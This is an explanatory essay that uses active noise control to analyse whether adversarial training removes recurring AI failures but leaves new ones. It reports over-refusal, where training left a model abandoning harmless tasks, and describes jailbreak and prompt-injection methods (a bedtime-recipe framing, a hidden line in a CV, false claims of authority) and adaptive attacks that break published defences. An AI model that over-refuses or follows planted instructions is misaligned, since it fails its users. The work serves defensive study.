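# Periodic and Random Noise, Recurring and New AI Failures: What Training Against Known Patterns Can Remove

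## The question and the terms it needs

Active noise control reduces a sound by playing a second sound that is its inverse at the listener's position. When the pressure of the unwanted wave rises, the pressure of the added wave falls, so the two largely cancel. Paul Lueg first patented the idea in 1936, and by the late 1980s pilots could buy headsets that used it. The method works much better on an engine's hum than on a hiss. The hum repeats, so a controller can predict the next cycle from the last few and prepare its inverse. A hiss has no such pattern, so if the microphone picks it up only as it reaches the ear, most of it remains. Engineers call the remaining sound the residual.

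AI failures might divide in the same way. Some recur. For example, somebody finds a phrasing that gets a chatbot to break its rules and posts it, and other people copy it for months. Others work in a way nobody has recorded before. Developers routinely train their systems on the failures they have collected. Does that training remove the recurring failures, and does it leave the rate of new ones unchanged?

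The comparison with noise is a hypothesis, and there are two reasons to doubt it. First, sound waves add, so in the simplest case removing the hum leaves the hiss exactly as loud as it was. A neural network is not a sum of separate parts, and training on one failure can change its behaviour on quite different inputs, for better or worse. Second, people who attack AI systems change what they try in response to defences, while an engine sounds the same whether or not a passenger puts on headphones.

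### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and adversarial training

Much of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from the time of GPT-4, Nicholas Carlini recalled a well-known example in which the user asks for a dangerous recipe, presenting it as something a mother used to read aloud at bedtime.

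A prompt injection is a set of instructions that a third party hides in material an AI agent reads, in order to divert the agent from its user's task. An agent is a model that can act, for instance by sending email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The line can work because the model receives the request and the CV as one continuous text, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

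Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. Refusal is a good response to a jailbreak, but an agent screening CVs fails the recruiter if it stops work whenever a CV contains an odd sentence. It has to ignore the planted line and still score the CV.

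Adversarial training is a common defence against both. Developers collect inputs that make the model fail, pair each with the behaviour they want instead, and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that fix how it turns input into output. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single formula, for programs that label images:

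$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The weights are θ, and *x* is an ordinary input with correct answer *y*, drawn from the data 𝒟. The loss *L* grows as the output gets further from *y*. The attacker may alter *x* by any change δ in an allowed set *S*, for example all changes too small for a person to notice. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each input, we find the allowed change that gives the highest loss. We then average these losses over inputs and choose the weights that make the average as small as possible. If the result is close to zero, hardly any attack in *S* works, but the formula gives no guarantee against attacks outside *S*.

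Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so people search for it. The search works fairly well for images because the slope of the loss shows which way to change each pixel. Carlini describes attack and training as the same procedure, applied to the input in an attack and to the weights in training. Mądry and colleagues started such a search from 100,000 random points around individual test images, and the runs ended at very similar losses. This is some evidence that no nearby point had a much higher loss, though they allowed that isolated ones might exist.

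Text takes most of this reassurance away. A word cannot change by a small amount, so the slope is a poor guide. The set *S* would have to be something like "everything a person might type". Carlini adds that nobody knows how to write down a function that equals 1 exactly when an answer explains how to build a bomb. In practice developers put a list *A* in the place of *S*, holding the attacks that some search or some group of people has turned up. Since *A* is only a part of *S*,

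$$\max_{\delta\in A} L \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in S} L$$

and the size of the gap is unknown. "Worst" has come to mean the worst that this search found.

Training a model on more known attacks does not necessarily make it more resistant to new ones. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attackers against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 working prompt injections and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set and tested both copies with three attacks absent from the training. The most successful of these attacks worked on 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's injections and 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. The researchers think this is probably because PISmith had found the same few tricks many times.

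The test is small. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, points out that the percentages amount to 19 tasks against 11 out of 40, and that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already broken them. The larger set of attacks did worse in three of the four set-ups, but in two of those three the difference was only one or two tasks. The experiment does establish that the number of attacks in a training set is a poor guide to the protection it gives.

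A system can also make any attack fail by refusing nearly everything. Over-refusal means refusing or blocking harmless requests, and adversarial training can cause it. In one of the set-ups tested by He and colleagues, training reduced a model's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 40% to 15%. They suspect that the model had learned to abandon a task whenever the data contained anything phrased as a command. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing how much harmless work the system still does.

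### What "novel" can mean

Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot with instructions never to give away the ending of a mystery. Customers discover that it will reveal the ending if they claim to be the book's editor checking the last page. The shop collects five hundred of these messages and trains the chatbot to refuse them, and then three more arrive.

One customer writes that she edited the novel and needs reminding how it ends. This is an old trick reworded, and if it works, it is a recurring failure, meaning a failure of a kind already seen, in nearly the same form. Another customer claims to be a lawyer for a film company who must confirm the culprit's name for a contract. No training message mentioned lawyers or films, but anyone sorting the messages would put this one with the false claims of authority. It is a variant, meaning a failure that a person would put in a known class but that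 differs from every example in the training. A third customer claims no special role and asks for a quiz about the book with an answer key, which includes the murderer's name. This is a new class of failure, meaning one that works in a way no earlier example did.

Suppose the chatbot now refuses the editor almost every time, gives in to one lawyer in five, and writes the quiz as readily as before. The training stopped novel attacks if "novel" means newly worded, mostly stopped them if it includes variants, and did nothing to stop them if it means a new class of attack. People who disagree about whether adversarial training generalises may just be using "novel" differently.

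Comparing texts will not settle whether a failure is recurring or new. He et al. note that two injections can share almost no words and still use the same strategy, because names and account numbers dominate the comparison. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could earn its optional reward for variety by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text.

Whether an attack is a variant or a new class is a human judgement, and it depends on how finely the list divides attacks. An attack that needs a new entry in a long list may be a variant in a short one. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides single-message jailbreaks into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. For prompt injections, *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) lists 507 entries for a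 broader range of attacks, based on a review of 932 papers. People can also disagree when they use the same scheme. Two annotators who placed the same 115 attacks in a grid of 24 cells agreed on 86% of them.

Iyer and colleagues give some idea of how many attacks reported as new are still new after this sorting. One much-cited attack appears in the literature under 29 names, and only about 18% of the attacks newly reported in recent years have extended their taxonomy. They call this an apparent rate because their method may miss some attacks. The rate also covers only attacks in research papers, and researchers have every reason to look for something new, so it is weak evidence of what ordinary users type.

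### The failure rate in two parts

Write *K* for the set of kinds of failure that somebody had recorded when the training took place. The total number of failures in, say, a month is then

$$F \;=\; \sum_{k\in K} a_k\,p_k \;+\; U$$

where $a_k$ is how often people try kind *k*, $p_k$ is the share of those tries that work, and *U* counts failures of kinds nobody had yet seen. *K* has to stay fixed at the date of training. Otherwise each discovery would move failures out of *U* and into the sum, and *U* would shrink by bookkeeping alone.

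Variants belong in the sum, which makes $p_k$ an average. If a share $v_k$ of the tries are variants, then

$$p_k = (1-v_k)\,r_k + v_k\,s_k$$

with $r_k$ the success rate of the familiar forms and $s_k$ that of the variants. Training may push $r_k$ almost to zero and leave $s_k$ fairly high, and a test built from old examples would show only the fall in $r_k$.

The numbers in this bookshop example are invented. Each month 1,000 customers make a false claim of authority, 100 of them in a variant form, and 10 customers ask for the quiz. Before training, all of these attempts succeed 60% of the time, which gives 600 failures of the known kind and 6 of the unseen kind. After training, the familiar forms succeed 1% of the time and the variants 20%, so the known failures fall to 9 + 20 = 29. There are then three possibilities for the unseen failures.

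| | Known kinds | Kinds not yet seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 600 | 6 | 606 |
| Training shrinks the known part only | 29 | 6 | 35 |
| Training shrinks both parts | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Training shrinks the known part and enlarges the unseen part | 29 | 120 | 149 |

The last three rows are the hypotheses to test. If training reduces only the known kinds of failure, AI failures behave like the hum and the hiss. In that case, total failures drop by 94%, and new kinds rise from 1% of failures to 17% without becoming more common.

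Training would shrink both parts if the model learned something more general than the examples, such as checking whether an answer gives away the ending, regardless of who asks or why. Work on jailbreaks cited by Damianakis and Psounis offers some support for this. In that work, resistance to unseen attacks rose when the training set included a wider variety of techniques but stayed the same size.

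The unseen part could grow because customers who find the editor trick blocked try something else (the 120 in the table come from 200 customers who asked for a quiz), or because the training itself weakens the model elsewhere. Damianakis and Psounis report two signs of the second effect. In an experiment by He, Wang and colleagues (*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, 2026), adding training attacks that clustered on two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. Anthropic also found that training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted in. The first rise is modest, and pasted text is more a new place for an injection than a new trick, but both results show failures increasing, which the acoustic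 picture does not predict.

### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

Most published figures are attack success rates, which give either the share of attempts that work or the share of targets for which an attack works within a stated number of attempts. Their meaning depends on where the attacks came from.

A fixed attack set is a collection made beforehand and not adjusted to the defence under test. The MLCommons benchmark, a current example, uses representative attacks drawn only from existing work and keeps the selection secret so that developers cannot train on it. Such a set estimates $p_k$ for the kinds of attack it contains, but it weights each kind by its number of examples, which may differ from how often people try it. The set leaves out *U* by construction, because all its attacks belong to known kinds.

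An adaptive attacker is a person or program that changes its attack in response to how the defended system behaves. It can use a rewording, a variant or a new class of attack, whichever works first. Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. For one defence, a model trained on examples of prompt injection, the rate rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96% under adaptive attack. They conclude that training gives real protection only when the search for attacks runs inside the training loop, and then only "for the space of attacks used during optimization".

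The jump from 2% to 96% does not measure *U*, because part of such a gap comes from repeated tries. If each try has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker with 250 tries breaks 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%, of targets without any new kind of attack. Part of the gap may also come from the choice of tasks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the highest success rate, averaged over defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. But it tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen as vulnerable.

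An adaptive attacker can also miss whole kinds of failure. Damianakis and Psounis point out that a success rate measures how often a target breaks, not how many ways it breaks. They cite a Google DeepMind test in which the model Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to a single technique, the model resisted in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't make the most of it. So a high adaptive success rate proves that a defence can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often new kinds of failure will occur in ordinary use. Measuring that requires sorting the successes by kind and counting the ones that appear for the first time.

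## A steady tone and random noise in the same cancelling system

To cancel a sound, a system must have the inverse ready when the sound arrives. The simplest system that can attempt this has one microphone, one loudspeaker and a processor between them. The microphone stands where the listener wants quiet and picks up whatever the system fails to cancel, so engineers call it the error microphone. Bodson, Jensen and Douglas describe such a system at the University of Utah in *Active Noise Control for Periodic Disturbances*. One loudspeaker, about two feet from the microphone, made the noise. Another, about one foot from the microphone, played the inverse. The processor took 8,000 readings, called samples, from the microphone each second.

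### One cycle, and the delay in it

*Recent advances on active noise control* (Kajikawa, Gan and Kuo, 2012) describes a common version of the cycle. The microphone measures the pressure, which is the noise plus the loudspeaker's sound. The processor subtracts its estimate of the loudspeaker's sound to estimate the noise alone. It uses this estimate to compute the next output, which the loudspeaker plays. The microphone then measures what is left, and the processor uses that measurement to adjust its calculation for the next round.

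Converting between sound and numbers adds a delay, the calculation adds more, and the cancelling sound then has to travel to the microphone. Sound takes about 0.9 milliseconds to travel one foot, or about seven samples at 8,000 a second. Even with instant electronics, the cancelling sound from a loudspeaker a foot away would reach the microphone about seven samples after the noise it was calculated from. A second microphone nearer the source could detect the noise earlier, but this system has none, so it has to predict the noise from past measurements. Kajikawa and colleagues conclude that such a system can reduce only predictable noise.

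### Predicting a tone, a hiss and a rumble

A steady tone is perfectly predictable. Write *x*(*t*) for the sample at time *t*, and ω for the angle through which the wave advances between one sample and the next. Then

$$x(t) = 2\cos(\omega)\,x(t-1) - x(t-2)$$

This follows from the identity cos(*a* + *b*) + cos(*a* − *b*) = 2 cos *a* cos *b*, with *a* as the wave's angle at time *t* − 1 and *b* = ω. For a tone with six samples per cycle, ω is 60° and 2 cos ω is 1, so each sample equals the previous one minus the one before that. Starting from 0 and 0.87, the rule gives 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87 and 0, which completes the cycle. The processor needs the frequency, but two samples are enough to determine the loudness and the starting point. It can apply the rule to its own predictions to extend them as far ahead as the delay requires. If there are no other sources of error, the residual is zero.

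An engine's hum usually contains several tones, at a basic frequency and at multiples of it called harmonics. The combined sound repeats, so a processor can predict it from the previous period. Engineers call this method repetitive control. Bodson (2004) explains in *Rejection of Periodic Disturbances of Unknown and Time-Varying Frequency* that the controller's output at each moment is its output one period earlier plus a correction computed from the residual.

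In white noise, the idealised hiss, the samples average zero and are independent of one another. Suppose the processor uses past samples to make some guess *g* at the next one. If the noise has power σ², the average squared error is

$$E\big[(x-g)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + E\big[g^2\big]$$

because *x* is unrelated to anything in the past. The best guess is therefore zero, which means a silent loudspeaker and a residual as powerful as the original noise. A wrong guess costs something, too. A system that simply played the inverse of the last sample would double the power at the microphone.

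Most real noise falls somewhere between these two. Consider a rumble in which each sample is 0.95 times the previous one plus a fresh random amount, so that neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.95. The best prediction *D* samples ahead is 0.95^*D* times the latest sample, and the share of the power that remains is

$$1 - 0.95^{2D}$$

| Delay in samples | Share of the rumble's power that remains |
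|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 7 | 51% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 20 | 87% |

Sound takes seven samples to cross the foot of air in the Utah experiment, and at that delay about half the power would remain. The noise is the same in every row, and it is fairly predictable one sample ahead but close to random twenty samples ahead.

Joseph, Nelson and Elliott, in *Causality, Filtering and Prediction in Active Noise Control*, calculated how much noise remains after cancellation as the noise becomes more tone-like. They modelled the noise as white noise passed through a resonator, a device that rings at one frequency. The output is nearly white when heavy damping stops the ringing at once, and it becomes a pure tone when there is no damping. They then calculated how much a loudspeaker could cancel at points closer to the noise source than to the loudspeaker, where the loudspeaker has to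 play its sound before the source emits the noise. Almost all of the nearly white noise remained at these points, while the pure tone could be cancelled completely. With light damping and a loudspeaker one metre from the source, the squared pressure could still fall to less than a fifth of its original value at the points where the noise had to be predicted furthest ahead.

"Periodic" and "random" are thus the ends of a scale, and a noise's place on it depends partly on how far ahead the cancelling system has to predict. Variants of a known AI failure also differ by degree, in how close they are to the training examples. If failures behave like noise in this respect, training should remove most of the nearby variants and gradually fewer of the more distant ones.

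### The smallest possible prediction error

Could a cleverer processor do better on the rumble, or even on the hiss? The Kolmogorov–Szegő formula gives the smallest average squared error that any linear predictor can reach one sample ahead, when it has the whole past to work with. A linear predictor is one that multiplies past samples by fixed numbers and adds the results. The formula uses the noise's spectral density *f*(ω), which describes how its power is spread over frequencies. With *f* scaled so that its ordinary average is the noise's power, the smallest error is

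$$\sigma^2_{\min} = \exp\left\{\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \ln f(\omega)\,d\omega\right\}$$

Averaging the logarithms of the values and then undoing the logarithm gives their geometric mean, which is smaller than the ordinary average unless all the values are equal. Suppose half of the frequencies have a density of 1.9 and the other half 0.1. The ordinary average is 1, but the geometric mean is √(1.9 × 0.1), or about 0.44. A good predictor could then remove 56% of the power simply because some frequencies are louder than others.

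White noise has the same density at every frequency, so its geometric mean equals its ordinary average and prediction removes nothing. For the rumble, the formula gives 9.75% of the power, which agrees with the table's first row. A pure tone has all its power in a spike at one frequency and a density of zero everywhere else. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the geometric mean is zero, and so is the smallest error. *Distances between power spectral densities* points out that when a noise contains both a spike and a continuous spectrum, the error depends only on the continuous part. Adding a tone to a hiss therefore does not change the smallest prediction error, however loud the tone is.

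The formula also gives zero for some noise that does not sound periodic. A random noise with no power in some band of frequencies, however narrow, is perfectly predictable in theory. *On asymptotic behavior of the prediction error* (2021) considers spectra that touch zero at only one frequency but are so flat there that the error still goes to zero. These results assume an infinitely long record, though. *Asymptotic Performance of Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2025) notes that the error can approach zero as the record grows without reaching it after any finite number of samples. A real processor has a short record and a noisy microphone, so it gains little from this predictability.

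*Fundamental Limits of Prediction, Generalization, and Recursion* (2020) extends the bound from linear predictors to prediction algorithms of any kind. For Gaussian noise, in which the samples jointly follow bell curves, the limit is the same as for linear predictors, but for other noise it can be lower. For instance, a computer's random-number generator can produce a sequence that has a flat spectrum but follows an exact rule. A linear predictor can't predict this sequence, but a program that contains the rule and the starting value can predict every number. Noise can therefore have a pattern that a particular method fails to find.

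### What a timing error costs

So far the system has played exactly what it predicted, exactly when it should. Suppose instead that the inverse of a tone arrives *t* seconds late. For a tone of frequency *f* and amplitude 1, the amplitude of the residual is

$$2\,|\sin(\pi f t)|$$

Engineers state such changes in decibels, which are 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the amplitude ratio. A change of −20 decibels means a tenth of the amplitude and a hundredth of the power. Here are the results for an error of 0.1 milliseconds, a little less than one sample in the Utah system:

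| Frequency | Error as part of a cycle | Residual amplitude | Change in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 3.6° | 0.06 | −24 dB |
| 500 Hz | 18° | 0.31 | −10 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 36° | 0.62 | −4 dB |
| 1,667 Hz | 60° | 1.00 | 0 dB |
| 3,000 Hz | 108° | 1.62 | +4 dB |

The same small timing error can leave a low hum almost silent and make a high whistle louder than it was with the system off. *On spatial spillover in feedforward and feedback noise control* (Xie and Bernstein, 2017) plots this relationship. Two equal tones cancel when they are exactly opposite in phase, and the benefit disappears once they are 60° away from opposition. At low frequencies, 60° corresponds to a longer time, which is one reason active noise control works best there.

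If the timing error is constant, the system can correct it for a tone by shifting the output along the cycle, even by a whole cycle, since every cycle is the same. By the formula, an inverse that is 0.1 milliseconds late cancels a 10,000 Hz tone perfectly, because it arrives exactly one cycle late. A hiss doesn't repeat, so an inverse that arrives too late can't cancel a later stretch of it and only adds more noise.

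The microphone's position matters for a similar reason. Two waves that cancel at the microphone may reinforce each other a short distance away. Xie and Bernstein study a related effect, in which a controller reduces noise at its own microphone but amplifies it somewhere unmeasured. They show that with a single loudspeaker, the relation between the changes at the two places depends on the room and the equipment's position, so a different control algorithm cannot alter it.

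### The waterbed effect

Feedback means that the system computes the loudspeaker's output from the same microphone signal that the loudspeaker then changes. The quantity to follow is the sensitivity, |*S*(ω)|, which is the amplitude at frequency ω with the system on, divided by the amplitude with it off. A value of 0.1 means that the system reduces that frequency to a tenth, and a value above 1 means that it amplifies it. Hendrik Bode's work of the 1940s led to a limit on this quantity. For a system that works in samples, as given by Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, it is

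$$\int_0^{2\pi} \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega = 0$$

The logarithm is negative for reductions and positive for amplifications, and the two must balance over all frequencies. Pushing one part of the curve down therefore pushes another part up, which is why this is called the "waterbed effect". Gunter Stein lectured on this limit in 1989, and the lecture was printed as *Gunter Stein's Bode Lecture* (2003). Emami-Naeini and de Roover recall that he called it "conservation of sensitivity dirt".

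For the result to hold, the system must be linear, so that doubling the noise doubles the response, and it must not change over time. The system must be stable with the feedback on, and the loop must be stable with the feedback off and take at least one sample to respond. In continuous time, which has no samples, the loop's response must instead fall off at high frequencies at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency.

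When the loop is unstable by itself, the integral is above zero, so the amplifications outweigh the reductions. In Emami-Naeini and de Roover's example of a magnetic levitation system, the integral is 1.26, so the geometric mean of the sensitivity is 1.22, an amplification of 22%. The reductions can outweigh the amplifications if a loop responds fast enough. Their companion paper on continuous time gives an example in which the loop's response falls off only in proportion to frequency.

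*The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2025) presents a controller for nearly periodic disturbances that avoids the trade-off. With suitable settings, it suppresses fairly wide bands around a tone and its harmonics without amplifying the frequencies between them. Bode's result does not apply to the sampled version of Muramatsu's loop, which responds within the same sample and so does not meet the condition about delay. The system in this section cannot respond that fast, because its loudspeaker is a foot from its microphone, so the trade-off still holds for it.

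How much the system amplifies other frequencies depends on the width of the band it suppresses. The table assumes that a controller reduces a band to a tenth of its amplitude and spreads the amplification evenly over all other frequencies, which is the least harmful arrangement. The last column also assumes that the noise is white.

| Share of frequencies reduced | Change at all other frequencies | Total power of white noise |
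|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.02 dB | 1.004 times the original |
| 1% | +0.2 dB | 1.04 times |
| 10% | +2.2 dB | 1.5 times |
| 50% | +20 dB | 50 times |

The total power rises in every row, and no other arrangement would make it fall. The power of white noise with the system on is proportional to the ordinary average of |*S*|². That average is at least as large as the geometric mean, which Bode's integral fixes at 1. Feedback can still make a hiss less annoying by moving power to frequencies that people hear poorly.

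The same argument applies to noise with an uneven spectrum. The residual's spectrum is *f* × |*S*|², and its geometric mean equals that of *f* because the geometric mean of |*S*|² is 1. The residual's power can't be smaller than this value, which is the Kolmogorov–Szegő limit on prediction. A system reaches the limit when its residual is white, because it has then removed everything it could have predicted.

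A hum occupies a very narrow band, so a controller can remove it while amplifying other frequencies by no more than the amount in the table's first row. Xie and Bernstein note that this is not a problem for narrowband noise, because there is hardly any noise at the amplified frequencies. If a hiss accompanies the hum, however, removing the hum makes the hiss very slightly louder. Even in acoustics, then, the idea that removing one leaves the other untouched is an approximation, which is good for a single tone but poor for a system that tries to suppress half the spectrum. The rises in unseen failures that Damianakis and Psounis reported therefore fit the comparison a little better. Bode's result does not explain those rises, because its proof needs a linear system and a neural network is not linear, so it does not require a model that resists one kind of attack better to resist another kind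 worse.

### Following a tone that drifts

Real machines speed up and slow down, so a practical system has to find and track the tone's frequency. Engineers worked on steady tones first. Lueg's patent described cancelling them in ducts. In 1957 Willard Meeker built an earmuff that worked from about 50 to 500 Hz and reduced noise by up to 20 decibels. In 1986 G. Chaplin and R. Smith received a US patent for a method specifically for repetitive vibrations.

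When the frequency is known, the system has only two numbers to find. Its output is

$$u(t) = a\cos(\omega t) + b\sin(\omega t)$$

and the right *a* and *b* match the tone's loudness and timing. The processor multiplies the microphone signal by the cosine and averages the result. If the average is not zero, part of the residual is in step with the cosine, and the processor changes *a* to reduce it. It does the same with the sine and *b*. For this it needs to know how the path from loudspeaker to microphone shifts a tone, but only roughly. According to Kajikawa and colleagues, a standard algorithm of this type still settles if its estimate of the shift is wrong by anything less than 90°, provided that it adapts slowly.

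Bodson points out that this adaptive procedure is mathematically equivalent to a fixed linear controller as long as the frequency stays the same, so Bode's integral still applies. Adaptation does let the system start without advance information about how loud the tone is or where it is in its cycle.

An error in the frequency is more damaging, because its effect accumulates. If the noise is at 110 Hz and the system plays 111.1 Hz, a 1% error, the two sounds go from opposing to reinforcing each other in less than half a second. An adaptive system can keep correcting *a* and *b*, but its corrections always lag. Kajikawa and colleagues report that a 1% mismatch significantly degrades the noise reduction.

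*Adaptive Algorithms for the Rejection of Sinusoidal Disturbances with Unknown Frequency*, by Bodson and Douglas, presents two ways to deal with this. The indirect method estimates the frequency first and passes the estimate to a canceller of the kind just described. However, if the processor estimates the frequency from the residual, good cancellation removes the signal it needs to measure. Bodson recommends subtracting the loudspeaker's estimated contribution from the residual, so that the frequency estimator works on the noise as it would be with the system off. He notes that Chaplin and Smith's patent already contained this idea, though not every later paper on indirect methods adopted it.

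The direct method does both jobs at once. The processor keeps a running estimate of the tone's loudness and its angle in the cycle. It multiplies the microphone signal by the cosine and sine of that angle, then averages each product. When the estimates are nearly right, one average is proportional to the error in loudness and the other to the error in angle. If the angle keeps drifting in the same direction, the frequency estimate must be wrong, so the processor adjusts that too. Radio engineers use a similar arrangement, the phase-locked loop, to follow a signal's frequency.

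*Narrowband disturbance rejection using adaptive feedback algorithms* (Bodson and Douglas, 1997), from the Utah group, reports that the direct method reduced a tone of unknown frequency by 25 decibels, leaving about 0.3% of its power. Bodson and colleagues then tried the method on a 110 Hz tone together with its third harmonic at 330 Hz. They switched the canceller on after half a second of noise, with its initial frequency estimate set to 115 Hz, and it cancelled the noise within a fraction of a second. The processor had to find only one frequency because it derived the harmonic's frequency from its estimate of the basic one. Once it had locked on, it kept cancelling the noise even when the frequency changed over a wide range.

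A later experiment, which Bodson describes in his 2004 review, used two microphones and two loudspeakers in a small room, where reflections make cancellation harder. The noise had a basic frequency that swept from 130 to 150 Hz and a second harmonic at twice that frequency. The system reduced both components considerably, without a sensor on the source or advance knowledge of the frequency.

In a separate tracking test, the frequency rose from 148 to 176 Hz over 3.5 seconds, and the researchers removed the basic tone for half a second during the rise. An ordinary phase-locked loop lost track of the frequency. A version that also used the second harmonic followed it throughout, because it could locate the missing part of the pattern from the part that remained.

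A drifting hum is like a variant of a known AI failure because it is close to what was recorded earlier but not identical. The canceller can cancel the hum as it drifts because it keeps adjusting to the noise. But a language model's weights usually stay fixed between rounds of training, so they aren't adjusted for a new variant until the next round at the earliest.

These methods also succeed because they have very little to learn. Each tone has only a loudness, a frequency and a position in its cycle, and the Utah group had already measured the path from loudspeaker to microphone with test tones. Bodson re-ran a textbook simulation in which the controller had to learn both the disturbance and the behaviour of the system it was controlling. The error shrank roughly as one over the square root of time, so making it ten times smaller took a hundred times as long. When he made the simulated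 system slightly more realistic, the output grew without limit.

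## Random noise that is measured before it arrives

An active noise control system with one microphone cannot cancel random noise, because it has to predict the sound. With a second microphone closer to the source, the system can measure a stretch of hiss, compute its inverse and play that inverse when the hiss arrives, so it can cancel noise that has no pattern. Engineers call this feedforward control, and the early measurement is the reference signal.

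The simplest case is a long duct without echoes, where the noise passes the reference microphone first, then the loudspeaker, then the error microphone. *Infinite non-causality in active cancellation of random noise* (Friot, 2005) gives the ideal controller for this case. The controller reverses the sign of the reference signal, adjusts its loudness, and delays it by the time the noise takes to travel from the reference microphone to the loudspeaker. The same rule works for random noise, such as a hiss, and periodic noise, such as a hum.

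The waterbed effect does not apply here if the loudspeaker does not affect the reference signal. In practice, some of the loudspeaker's sound travels back up the duct to the reference microphone, and Kajikawa and colleagues warn that this can make the system unstable. A common remedy is to estimate the returning sound and subtract it from the microphone's signal.

### The causality condition

The inverse must reach the error microphone no later than the noise does:

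$$T_{\text{noise}} \;\ge\; T_{\text{electronics}} + T_{\text{loudspeaker}}$$

Here $T_{\text{noise}}$ is the noise's travel time from the reference microphone to the error microphone, and $T_{\text{loudspeaker}}$ is the travel time from the loudspeaker to the error microphone. Engineers call this the causality condition, because a system that breaks it would have to respond to the noise before measuring it.

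Suppose the two microphones are one metre apart in a duct, and the loudspeaker is 30 cm from the error microphone. Sound travels at 343 metres a second, so the noise takes 2.92 milliseconds to cover the metre and the loudspeaker's sound takes 0.87 milliseconds to reach the error microphone. That leaves 2.04 milliseconds for the electronics, or 16 samples at 8,000 a second. If the electronics needed 2.5 milliseconds, the engineer could move the reference microphone 16 cm further upstream.

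Headphones have far less time to respond. In *MUTE*, Shen, Roy and colleagues (2018) put the distance from a headphone's reference microphone to its loudspeaker at under a centimetre, which sound crosses in about 30 microseconds. The electronics and loudspeaker can easily need three times as long.

A system that misses the deadline has to predict the noise only over the time by which it is late. The table uses the earlier example of a rumble whose neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.95, with a system that takes seven samples to respond.

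| Samples of warning | Share of the rumble's power that remains | Share of the hiss's power that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 19% | 100% |
| 6 | 10% | 100% |
| 7 or more | 0% | 0% |

Each extra sample of lead time allows more of the rumble to be removed. For the hiss, up to six samples of lead time make no difference, but seven allow all of it to be removed.

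Zhang and Qiu, in *Causality study on a feedforward active noise control headset*, measured what happens when a real headset just misses the condition. They put it on a dummy head in an echo-free room and played noise between 100 and 4,000 Hz from about half a metre away. The reference microphone was on the outside of the earcup and the error microphone was inside, about 5 cm away. At 16,000 samples a second, the electronics and loudspeaker took about six samples to respond.

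With the source in line with the two microphones, the noise took seven samples to travel from the outer one to the inner one, and the system reduced it by 12.2 decibels. The researchers then moved the source by 90°, so that it was almost equally far from both microphones. The travel time fell to five samples and the reduction to 5.6 decibels, so the share of the noise power that remained rose from 6% to 28%. To test whether timing was the cause, they shifted the recorded signals by two samples, or an eighth of a millisecond, and recalculated the reductions. The first position now gave 5.4 decibels and the second 12.5, so timing accounts for nearly all of the difference.

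The system still achieved some reduction in the bad direction because the noise inside the earcup was not white. The earcup blocks high frequencies well, especially those above 2,400 Hz, and the noise that gets through is partly predictable. A real loudspeaker also spreads its response over several samples, so the change is less abrupt than in the table. For white noise, Zhang and Qiu calculated almost no reduction with fewer than four samples of warning and rapid improvement between five and fifteen.

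Moving the reference microphone off the headphone can give the system more time. Shen and colleagues put it on a wall and sent its signal to the ear by radio, which takes almost no time. If the noise passes the microphone one metre before it reaches the ear, the system gains about 3 milliseconds. In a University of Illinois announcement, Romit Roy Choudhury, one of the designers, compared the radio signal to lightning that arrives before the thunder.

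The researchers tested the system with white noise, using a dummy head with its ears uncovered. The system reduced the noise by about 14 decibels on average over frequencies up to 4,000 Hz, leaving roughly 4% of the power. A commercial headphone did 0.9 decibels better overall, but only with the help of its padding, and its active system worked only up to about 1,000 Hz. The test used a single noise source, though, and several volunteers said the commercial headphone was better at cancelling background hums.

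When a headphone cannot measure the noise early enough, designers can combine measurement with prediction. *Feedforward Active Speech Suppression Based on Time Series Prediction of Speech Signals* (2026) describes earlier work that used linear prediction of speech to make up for the missing time.

### The coherence limit

An early measurement helps only if it is closely related to the noise that arrives. Engineers measure this relation at each frequency by the squared coherence,

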